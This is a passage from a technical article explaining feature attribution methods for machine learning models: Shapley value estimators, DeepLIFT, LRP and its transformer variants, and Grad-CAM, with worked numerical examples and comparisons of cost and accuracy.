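Many orders lead to the same comparison. If the features in $C$ come before $i$, they can do so in $|C|!$ orders, and the remaining features can follow in $(d-|C|-1)!$ orders. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the same value as a sum over coalitions:

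$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(d-|C|-1)!}{d!}\Big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\Big]$$

In the example with the maximum, the first feature added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, while in the example with the minimum, only the second raises the score, also by 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets 1/2 in both examples, so the attributions add up to the score.

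The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms familiar from IG: completeness (which game theorists call efficiency), linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Here, symmetry means that features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit, and the dummy axiom means that a feature that never adds anything gets none.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used this approach to explain single predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and derived the same formula from a different set of properties. The most important of these is consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution must not fall.

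### Why Shapley values and IG can disagree

Now take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. The Shapley value uses four points:

| Features present | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 3) | 0 |
| both | (1, 3) | 1 |

Whichever feature is added second raises the output by 1, so each gets 1/2. IG instead follows the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller value. The derivative is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ all along the line, so IG gives $x_1$ the whole score.

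*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses this example and calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 2 has no effect on the score, but removing it eliminates the entire score. IG's result reflects the fact that $x_2$ could be lower without changing the score, whereas the Shapley value would be the same if $x_2$ were 1 or 100. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result doesn't make IG wrong, because consistency compares only coalitions and IG uses points between them.

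An attacker who can change each feature only slightly should lower $x_1$, as both IG and the gradient show. An attacker who can delete features could delete either one, which fits their equal Shapley values. But the Shapley values are also equal for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, where deleting one feature doesn't change the output. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all coalitions, while an attacker who deletes one feature from an intact input needs its effect only in the coalition of all the other features.

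### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to take its place. There are three common choices. Writing $S$ for the model's score, $x_C$ for the present features and $\bar{C}$ for the absent ones, they are

$$v_{\text{base}}(C) = S(x_C, x'_{\bar{C}}), \qquad v_{\text{int}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[S(x_C, x'_{\bar{C}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(X) \mid X_C = x_C\big]$$

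SHAP and related methods remove a feature by replacing its value, which they can do in three ways. The first takes the replacement from a fixed baseline $x'$. The second, called the interventional or marginal average, takes replacements from many real examples and averages the model's scores. The third, called the conditional average, does the same but uses only examples that match the input on the features still present.

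When features are correlated, the choice can decide which of them get credit. Suppose that two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with the same probability, and that the model's score is simply $x_1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the results are:

| Absent features take | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
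| interventional values | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| conditional values | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional average gives $x_2$ half the credit, although the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game and not to the model. In the game, learning that $x_2$ is 1 changes the average output because $x_1$ must then be 1 as well. Chen and colleagues describe a real mortality risk model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still ranked the index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. This can help someone check whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the model computes.

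The interventional average gives $x_2$ an attribution of zero, but computing it requires evaluating the model at $(1, 0)$, an input that never occurs. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such implausible inputs can distort attributions. They are a particular concern with photographs, where a patchwork of two images may be unlike anything in the training data. A fixed baseline has the same problem, and the choice of baseline is also arbitrary. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model includes a person's sex. With an all-zero baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

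Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the interventional and conditional definitions agree only when the features are independent. "SHAP value" can therefore mean different things. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional average, but to estimate it they assumed the features were independent, which turns the conditional average into the interventional one.

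The reasons for using the interventional average instead of the conditional one are largely practical. Hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there are too few matching examples to average, and conditional estimates usually require training a second model. The interventional average needs no extra training, but with 50 background examples it takes 50 forward passes per coalition, compared with one for a fixed baseline.

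### Why exact values are expensive

There are $2^d$ coalitions. An image divided into 16 patches has 65,536 of them, and one divided into 30 has over a billion. If nothing is known about the model, computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every coalition. Each has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so two models that differ on only one coalition have different Shapley values.

Knowing how the model works doesn't help in general. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that computing Shapley values is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can compute them for every game in time polynomial in $d$. These proofs concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out good estimates or fast exact algorithms for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with interventional values, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.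 Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm for the maximum of $d$ inputs that takes on the order of $d^2$ steps.

Decision trees are the most useful exception. A tree tests one feature of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The prediction is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and IG is useless. TreeSHAP uses the fact that whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the way there.

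With a fixed baseline, the calculation for one leaf is short. Suppose that $a$ features pass their tests only with the input's values, $b$ features pass only with the baseline's values, and any others pass with both. The model then reaches the leaf exactly when all $a$ features are present and all $b$ are absent. If the leaf's prediction is $y$, it contributes

$$+\,y\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \ \text{ to each of the } a \text{ features}, \qquad -\,y\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \ \text{ to each of the } b \text{ features}$$

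Each fraction is the share of orders in which adding that feature switches the leaf on or off. Because Shapley values are linear, the contributions add up over all leaves and all trees in an ensemble. Interventional TreeSHAP computes this sum exactly, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines.

A second version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no baselines. When the tree tests an absent feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. For a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $H$, its running time grows as $LH^2$. It only approximates the conditional average, so its results are biased even though it uses no random sampling.

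Neural networks have no comparable exact method. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, passes approximate Shapley values backwards through the layers. The alternative is to sample coalitions.

### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. It draws a random order, starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time and records each change in the score. It repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's changes. Each order takes $d$ forward passes, plus one pass shared by all orders for the score with every feature absent. The intermediate scores cancel, so the attributions from each order add up exactly to the total change in the score.

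*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a 100-by-100-pixel photograph. If each pixel is a feature, a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 forward passes. That is about as much computation as 5,000 gradient evaluations, far more than IG needs. Users therefore usually group pixels into patches. With 16 patches, 100 orderings take about 1,600 forward passes.

The estimates also contain random error. In the example with the minimum, each order gives $x_1$ either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 orders, the standard error of the average is 0.05, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders.

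Another variant samples each feature separately. This uses about twice as many forward passes, because neighbouring features no longer share them, but it can take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most.

### Fitting a linear model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approaches the problem as a regression. For an image, it works as follows:

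1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out random sets of superpixels and record the classifier's output for each altered image.
3. Give each altered image a weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Select a small number of superpixels, ten in one example, and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the output from which of them are present.

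The coefficients are the attributions. For text, LIME removes words instead of superpixels. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from the Inception image network. Hardware is much faster now, but LIME still needs the same number of forward passes. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that removing superpixels cannot explain every model. For example, no single patch explains why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

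LIME's coefficients are generally not Shapley values, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. The minimum shows what can go wrong. Its four coalitions have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not. For the intact input this predicts 3/4, but the score is 1. Giving the intact input a larger weight narrows the gap, but no finite weight closes it.

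Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights does give Shapley values:

$$w(C) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|C|}\,|C|\,(d-|C|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the linear model must match both scores exactly. In the example, the constant must therefore be 0 and the two coefficients must sum to 1. The coefficients that best fit the other two coalitions are 1/2 each, which are the Shapley values. With 16 patches, a coalition of one or 15 patches has 3,432 times the weight of a coalition of eight. Very small and very large coalitions show most directly how the score changes when a single patch is present alone or is the only one missing.

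KernelSHAP samples coalitions according to these weights, evaluates the model on them and solves the regression. Each evaluation helps estimate every feature's Shapley value, and in Lundberg and Lee's experiments KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than permutation sampling for similar accuracy.

### How accuracy grows with the number of calls

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that a wide range of estimators, including KernelSHAP, follow the same rule. With $m$ sampled coalitions,

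$$\text{mean squared error} \approx \frac{V}{m}$$

where $V$ depends on the model and the estimator. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many calls. The rule is accurate once $m$ is somewhat larger than the number of features, by a factor that grows as a power of its logarithm.

Better estimators reduce $V$. One way is to fit a simple stand-in model whose Shapley values are easy to compute, and use the sampled coalitions only to correct for the difference between it and the original model. A closer fit leaves less to estimate by sampling. Liu and colleagues found that KernelSHAP implicitly does something similar with a linear stand-in. Their estimator, EASE, uses some of its calls to learn both a stand-in and a good way to sample, and had lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of calls.

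Paired sampling is a simpler improvement that evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement, in which the present and absent features swap places. Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on boosted tree models, using TreeSHAP for the exact answers. KernelSHAP with paired sampling was the most accurate for a given number of samples on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, the methods that concentrate on the most variable features did better. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because many of those features hardly matter. When they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, these methods lost the least accuracy.

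### OddSHAP and the half of the model that cancels

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explained why pairing works so well. Any game is the sum of an odd and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(C) = \frac{v(C) - v(\bar{C})}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(C) = \frac{v(C) + v(\bar{C})}{2}$$

Swapping present and absent features flips the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, because the even part's contributions cancel. If feature $i$ joins coalition $C$ in one order, it joins the complement of $C \cup \{i\}$ in the reverse order. For an even game, its contributions in the two orders are $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$ and $v(C) - v(C \cup \{i\})$, which add up to zero. Since every order has a reverse, the total over all orders is also zero.

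For example, the minimum and the maximum at $(1, 1)$ both have the odd part $-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2$ and differ only in the even part, so their Shapley values are the same, although the minimum needs both features and the maximum needs only one. With paired sampling, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part no longer adds error to the attributions.

OddSHAP models the odd part in more detail. It evaluates pairs of coalitions and fits boosted trees to the results. From these trees it selects the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, such as three or five, because interactions among even numbers cancel. It then fits a regression on the single features and these interactions, and computes the Shapley values from the regression's coefficients.

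Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with about 100 calls per feature. The table shows the mean squared error for four of those tasks, in units of 0.00001. LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP. RegressionMSR uses boosted trees as a stand-in, then corrects the trees' error.

| Estimator | Image network, 16 patches | Text network, 14 tokens | Cancer data, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features |
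|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 12 | 62 | 11 | 350 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.5 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 62 |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 | 3.1 | 30 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.42 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks, but its large gains were on tree models, for which TreeSHAP already computes exact Shapley values. RegressionMSR was slightly better on the two neural networks. Another method, which assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero, beat OddSHAP on the cancer data with an error of 0.064, but its error on the image network was 53, worse than permutation sampling. Interactions among many features evidently matter in deep networks, which makes their Shapley values harder to estimate with few model calls.

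OddSHAP also needs a reasonably large budget. With fewer than ten calls per feature, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees. Very large budgets make the regression slow, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of calls unless the user limits the number of interactions.

For the image network, OddSHAP used 1,705 of the 65,536 coalitions and had a typical error of about 0.004 per patch. Its forward passes took about as much computation as 850 gradient evaluations and produced 16 numbers, one for each patch. IG usually needs at most 300 gradient evaluations and gives a number for every pixel.

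### Choosing each coalition from earlier results

The estimators described so far mostly draw coalitions from a distribution fixed in advance. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses them one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts every coalition's score and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, updates the model and repeats. This should help most when only a few features interact, since the usual sampling schemes treat all coalitions of the same size alike.

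Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 games with 8 to 101 players and a limit of 512 evaluations. The games included image classifiers with 9 to 16 patches, and tasks where evaluating one coalition means retraining a model. ShaplEIG was almost always at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR. Much of the gain came from how it chooses coalitions. Using the same Gaussian process but choosing the coalition with the most uncertain score often gave worse results than choosing at random. A very uncertain score may have little influence on the Shapley values.

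The drawback is that choosing coalitions takes time. Refitting the Gaussian process took up to about two minutes per step for games with up to 16 players, and up to about 25 minutes for the largest games, although ShaplEIG doesn't refit at every step for those. This is acceptable when each evaluation requires training a model. But an image classifier can evaluate thousands of coalitions in two minutes, so evaluating more random coalitions is usually a better use of the time.

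## Can a single backward pass do better than the gradient?

A gradient evaluation passes derivatives backwards through a network, one layer at a time. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and related methods also make a single backward pass, but they change what each layer passes back. Some of them credit features that the gradient misses, without the dozens or hundreds of gradient evaluations that IG needs. However, most of them lack some of IG's guarantees, and existing software takes several times as long to run LRP as to compute a gradient.

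### Differences in place of derivatives

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both the input and a reference, which is their word for a baseline. DeepLIFT then replaces the derivative of each neuron with a ratio of differences. If a neuron receives $z$ and outputs $h$, and $z^0$ and $h^0$ are the values for the reference, its multiplier is

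$$m = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z} = \frac{h - h^0}{z - z^0}$$

This is the Rescale rule. In linear layers, the multipliers are the weights. Multipliers combine backwards through the network as derivatives do in the chain rule. A feature's attribution is its total multiplier times its difference from the reference.

Take a small network with two layers of weights:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 + 2$$

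For the input $(1, 2)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$, its values are:

| | Reference | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $z_2 = 1 - x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first neuron's multiplier is 4/5 = 0.8 and the second's is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The total multiplier is $3 \cdot 0.8 = 2.4$ for $x_1$ and $1 \cdot 0.8 + (-1)\cdot 0.5 \cdot (-2) = 1.8$ for $x_2$. Multiplying these by the input differences, 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, gives attributions of 2.4 and 3.6, which add up to the score of 6.

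The gradient at the input is $(3, 1)$, so gradient times input gives 3 and 2. This leaves out the effect of the second neuron, which is off at the input and so has a derivative of zero. That neuron is off only because $x_2$ rose from 0 to 2. Switching it off added 2 to the score, and DeepLIFT credits $x_2$ with that increase.

In this example, DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as IG. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, $z_1$ and $z_2$ change at a constant rate, so each multiplier equals the neuron's average derivative on the line. The two methods agree for any network with a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, the inputs to later neurons no longer change at a constant rate, and the methods can differ.

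DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that switches on at $x = 10$. At $x = 10.1$ its output is 0.1, but gradient times input gives $x$ an attribution of 10.1 and the bias an attribution of −10. Just below the threshold, both attributions are zero. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives $x$ an attribution of 0.1 at $x = 10.1$.

Like IG, the Rescale rule gives all the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller feature. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately. It averages the effect of adding the positive part first and adding it second, which amounts to a Shapley value with two players. At $(1, 3)$, one way to compute the minimum is $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The positive part of the ReLU's input is 1 and the negative part is −3. Adding the positive part first raises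 the ReLU's output by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its contribution is 0.5. The negative part contributes −0.5. Both features therefore get 1/2, which matches their Shapley values. However, RevealCancel is noisier, and in a network that classified DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using it only in the last layers.

### Dividing the score layer by layer

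LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no reference. It starts with the score itself, called the relevance of the output, and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. The most basic version is the ε-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, $b_j$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number with the sign of $z_j$ that prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged.

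In the example network, ignoring $\varepsilon$, the output has a relevance of 6. Since $y = 4 - 0 + 2$, the first neuron gets 4, the second gets 0 and the output bias gets 2. The first neuron's input is $3 + 2 - 1$, so its relevance of 4 splits into 3 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and −1 for its bias. The total, including both biases, is still 6, but the two features get the same scores as with gradient times input.

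In any ReLU network, the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input if $\varepsilon$ is negligible and the biases keep their share of the relevance, so it recovers nothing that gradient times input misses. Each neuron's relevance equals its output times the derivative of the score with respect to that output. Dividing by $z_j$ cancels the neuron's output and leaves $x_i$ times the ordinary chain rule. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for networks without biases, so they don't need the condition on biases.

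Other versions of LRP differ from the gradient. The γ-rule gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. This reduces the noise that arises when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

### Why equivalent networks can get different attributions

DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance because its multipliers depend on where a network applies its thresholds. In the earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ at $(3, 1)$ with a reference of zero, the last ReLU's input changes by 2 and its output by 1. Its multiplier of 0.5 halves both contributions, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. The equivalent network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ subtracts the 1 inside the ReLU for $x_1$, so the threshold reduces only the contribution of $x_1$, and the attributions are 2 and −1.

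LRP gives the same two pairs of numbers if it excludes biases from the division, as some versions do. If it includes them, it gives 3 and −1 for both networks, because it then equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function.

### Averaging over references

DeepLIFT's result depends on its reference, just as IG's depends on the baseline. Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT over many references. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares this averaging to the step from IG to expected gradients. Deep SHAP's attributions approximate Shapley values and add up to the input's score minus the average score of the references.

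In the example network, a second reference of $(1, 0)$, where the score is 2, gives DeepLIFT attributions of 0 and 4. The averages over both references are 1.2 and 3.8, compared with exact Shapley values of 1.25 and 3.75. The approximation is close here, but errors can grow larger from layer to layer in a deep network. Each reference also needs its own backward pass, so 100 references take about as much computation as IG with 100 interpolation points.

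### Stopping at a late layer

Grad-CAM doesn't carry the attribution back to the pixels. It stops at a late layer of a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional one, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map shows where in the image the network detected some pattern. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(u, v)$ and a map has $Z$ positions, Grad-CAM computes

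$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The weight $a_k$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to feature map $k$, averaged over the map, and $M$ is the heat map. Grad-CAM takes less computation than a full input gradient because its backward pass covers only the layers after the feature maps.

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that users choose the last convolutional layer as a compromise between meaning and spatial detail. In a standard ResNet-50, that layer has 7 by 7 positions, so the map has 49 values for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class, and the values need not add up to the score. An attacker could use such a map to choose a region, but not to decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel in it.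 Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by multiplying the map by a modified gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this gradient discards negative values during the backward pass, so it can miss features that count against the class.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

The original LRP rules do not work well for some operations in transformers. An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each word or image patch. The weights also depend on the input. To compute them, the layer multiplies two other sets of vectors, the queries and the keys, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers used relevance rules only within the attention blocks.

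Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the missing operations:

- When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half of the product's relevance. This is the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero. Without the halving, the total relevance would double.
- The softmax passes back $R_i = x_i\,(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j)$, where $x_i$ is its input, $s_i$ its output and $R'$ the relevance of the outputs. Some relevance disappears in this step, because a softmax has nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.
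- Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, pass relevance back unchanged.

Because relevance is lost in the softmax, the attributions no longer add up to the score. Forcing them to add up is worse. In an example with the language model Llama 2, it produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an earlier method that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only to the values. For the first two columns below, they removed parts of the input, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's score, where a larger area is better. The last column is the percentage of questions for which the most relevant word fragment was part of the correct answer.

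| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2 7B, next word | Mixtral 8x7B, questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 56 |
| IG, 20 points | 1.54 | 4.05 | 68 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96 |

For photographs, nearly all of the improvement over the older CP-LRP came from the γ-rule, not the new attention rules. Achtibat and colleagues also chose the γ settings using this kind of removal test, while IG had only 20 integration points, the bottom of its recommended range. The new rules made a larger difference in Mixtral, whose router selects parts of the network for each word fragment. They improved on CP-LRP by 46 percentage points, 20 from the attention rules and the rest from similar rules for other parts of the model.

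AttnLRP's halving rule creates a new violation of implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, which is 24. The rule assigns the features 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. In the paper's experiments with the language model BERT, CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing one word at a time, although it does worse on tests that remove many. The choice of test therefore partly determines which method looks more accurate.

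AttnLRP is still used despite these problems. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it to analyse why language models fail by attributing the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) finds that earlier rules omitted attribution to the positions of words or patches.

DynamicLRP, from Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, makes LRP easier to apply to new architectures. It defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. These covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 different models. On ViT-B-16 it scored the same as AttnLRP in a removal test and ran faster. Lee and Millan Arias measured the following speeds, in iterations per second:

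| Method | ViT-B-16 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (ViT) or raw gradient (VGG) | 59.9 | 156.8 |
| AttnLRP (ViT) or an older LRP library (VGG) | 6.0 | 29.4 |
| DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 21.8 |

LRP took 5 to 10 times as long as a gradient in these tests, even though it makes only one backward pass. Much of the extra time may be software overhead. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements the ε-rule as gradient times input with small changes to the derivatives of certain layers, which should add little computation. With existing software, however, an attacker could compute the gradients at several IG interpolation points in the time one LRP attribution takes.

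### Networks where one gradient gives exact IG

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, change the network instead of the attribution method. They prove that if a network has no biases and uses suitable activations, such as ReLU, IG from a zero baseline exactly equals gradient times input.

The proof relies on homogeneity, which means that multiplying the input by any $\alpha > 0$ multiplies the score by $\alpha$ as well:

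$$S(\alpha x) = \alpha S(x)$$

A linear layer without a bias has this property, and so do ReLU, max pooling and average pooling. A network built only from these layers has it too, provided that the score is a logit and not a probability. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

After cancelling $\alpha$, this shows that the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, apart from zero itself. The average in the IG formula is therefore just the gradient at the input:

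$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Without its biases, the example network has a score of 5 at $(1, 2)$, and both methods give 3 and 2. The score rises in proportion to $\alpha$ along the line, so it cannot level off there. DeepLIFT also gives these values, because every neuron's reference value is zero and its multiplier $h/z$ equals its derivative. Hesse and colleagues also cover scores that grow as $\alpha^k$, for which IG is gradient times input divided by $k$. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, gradient times input is 24 for each feature and $k$ is 3, so IG gives each feature 24/3 = 8.

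Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases to find out how much removing the biases reduces accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of photographs whose correct class has one of the network's five highest scores.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy with biases | 79.21 | 90.44 | 92.56 |
| Top-5 accuracy without biases | 78.54 | 90.25 | 91.12 |
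| Difference between gradient times input and IG, with biases (%) | 79.0 | 97.8 | 93.8 |
| Difference between gradient times input and IG, without biases (%) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The small remaining differences in the last row come from approximating IG numerically. The time saved matters most when a calculation needs a new attribution at every step. Hesse and colleagues used the single-pass method to train networks with a penalty on their attributions. They estimate that training ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with expected gradients and 32 references.

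The result applies only to a zero baseline, and it excludes standard transformers because softmax is not homogeneous. Hesse and colleagues advise checking how much accuracy each new network loses without biases. An attacker cannot remove the biases from someone else's model, but could train a surrogate without them for a transfer attack. IG on that surrogate would take no more compute than a gradient, but there would be little reason to use it. It would equal gradient times input, and a sign step with that differs from one with the raw gradient only at black pixels.

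## Are these methods more accurate than a raw gradient?

IG and SHAP measure a feature's contribution to a score more accurately than the raw gradient does on functions simple enough to work out by hand. On real networks the evidence is mixed, and IG did slightly worse than the gradient in a large benchmark. The gradient is better for predicting the effect of a small change to the input, where IG and SHAP can be no better than guessing.

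### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Nobody knows how much each pixel really contributed to a large network's score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that we would not need to estimate the contributions if we knew them. If a map for a photograph of a cow highlights the grass, the map may be wrong, or the network may recognise cows by the grass around them. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, and a bad result can come from the method, from the network's behaviour on unusual test images, or from a test that measures something other than accuracy.

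The definition of a contribution is also open to dispute. IG and the Shapley value can divide the same score differently, as they do when the score is the minimum of two features, and no experiment can show which is right.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

In a deletion test, the researcher blacks out pixels or otherwise replaces them in batches, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and runs the classifier again after each batch. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Both tests are popular because they need only forward passes through an existing network and so take little compute.

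Walker and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet photographs with three networks, and IDG beat IG, Guided IG and AGI. They did not include the raw gradient or SHAP, so their results only compare IG and its variants with each other.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) did include the gradient in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They replaced patches of each photograph with a blurred copy and compared the resulting changes in the output with the attributions. LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG, as did guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU. In Achtibat and colleagues' removal tests on transformers, IG did better than gradient times input but much worse than LRP.

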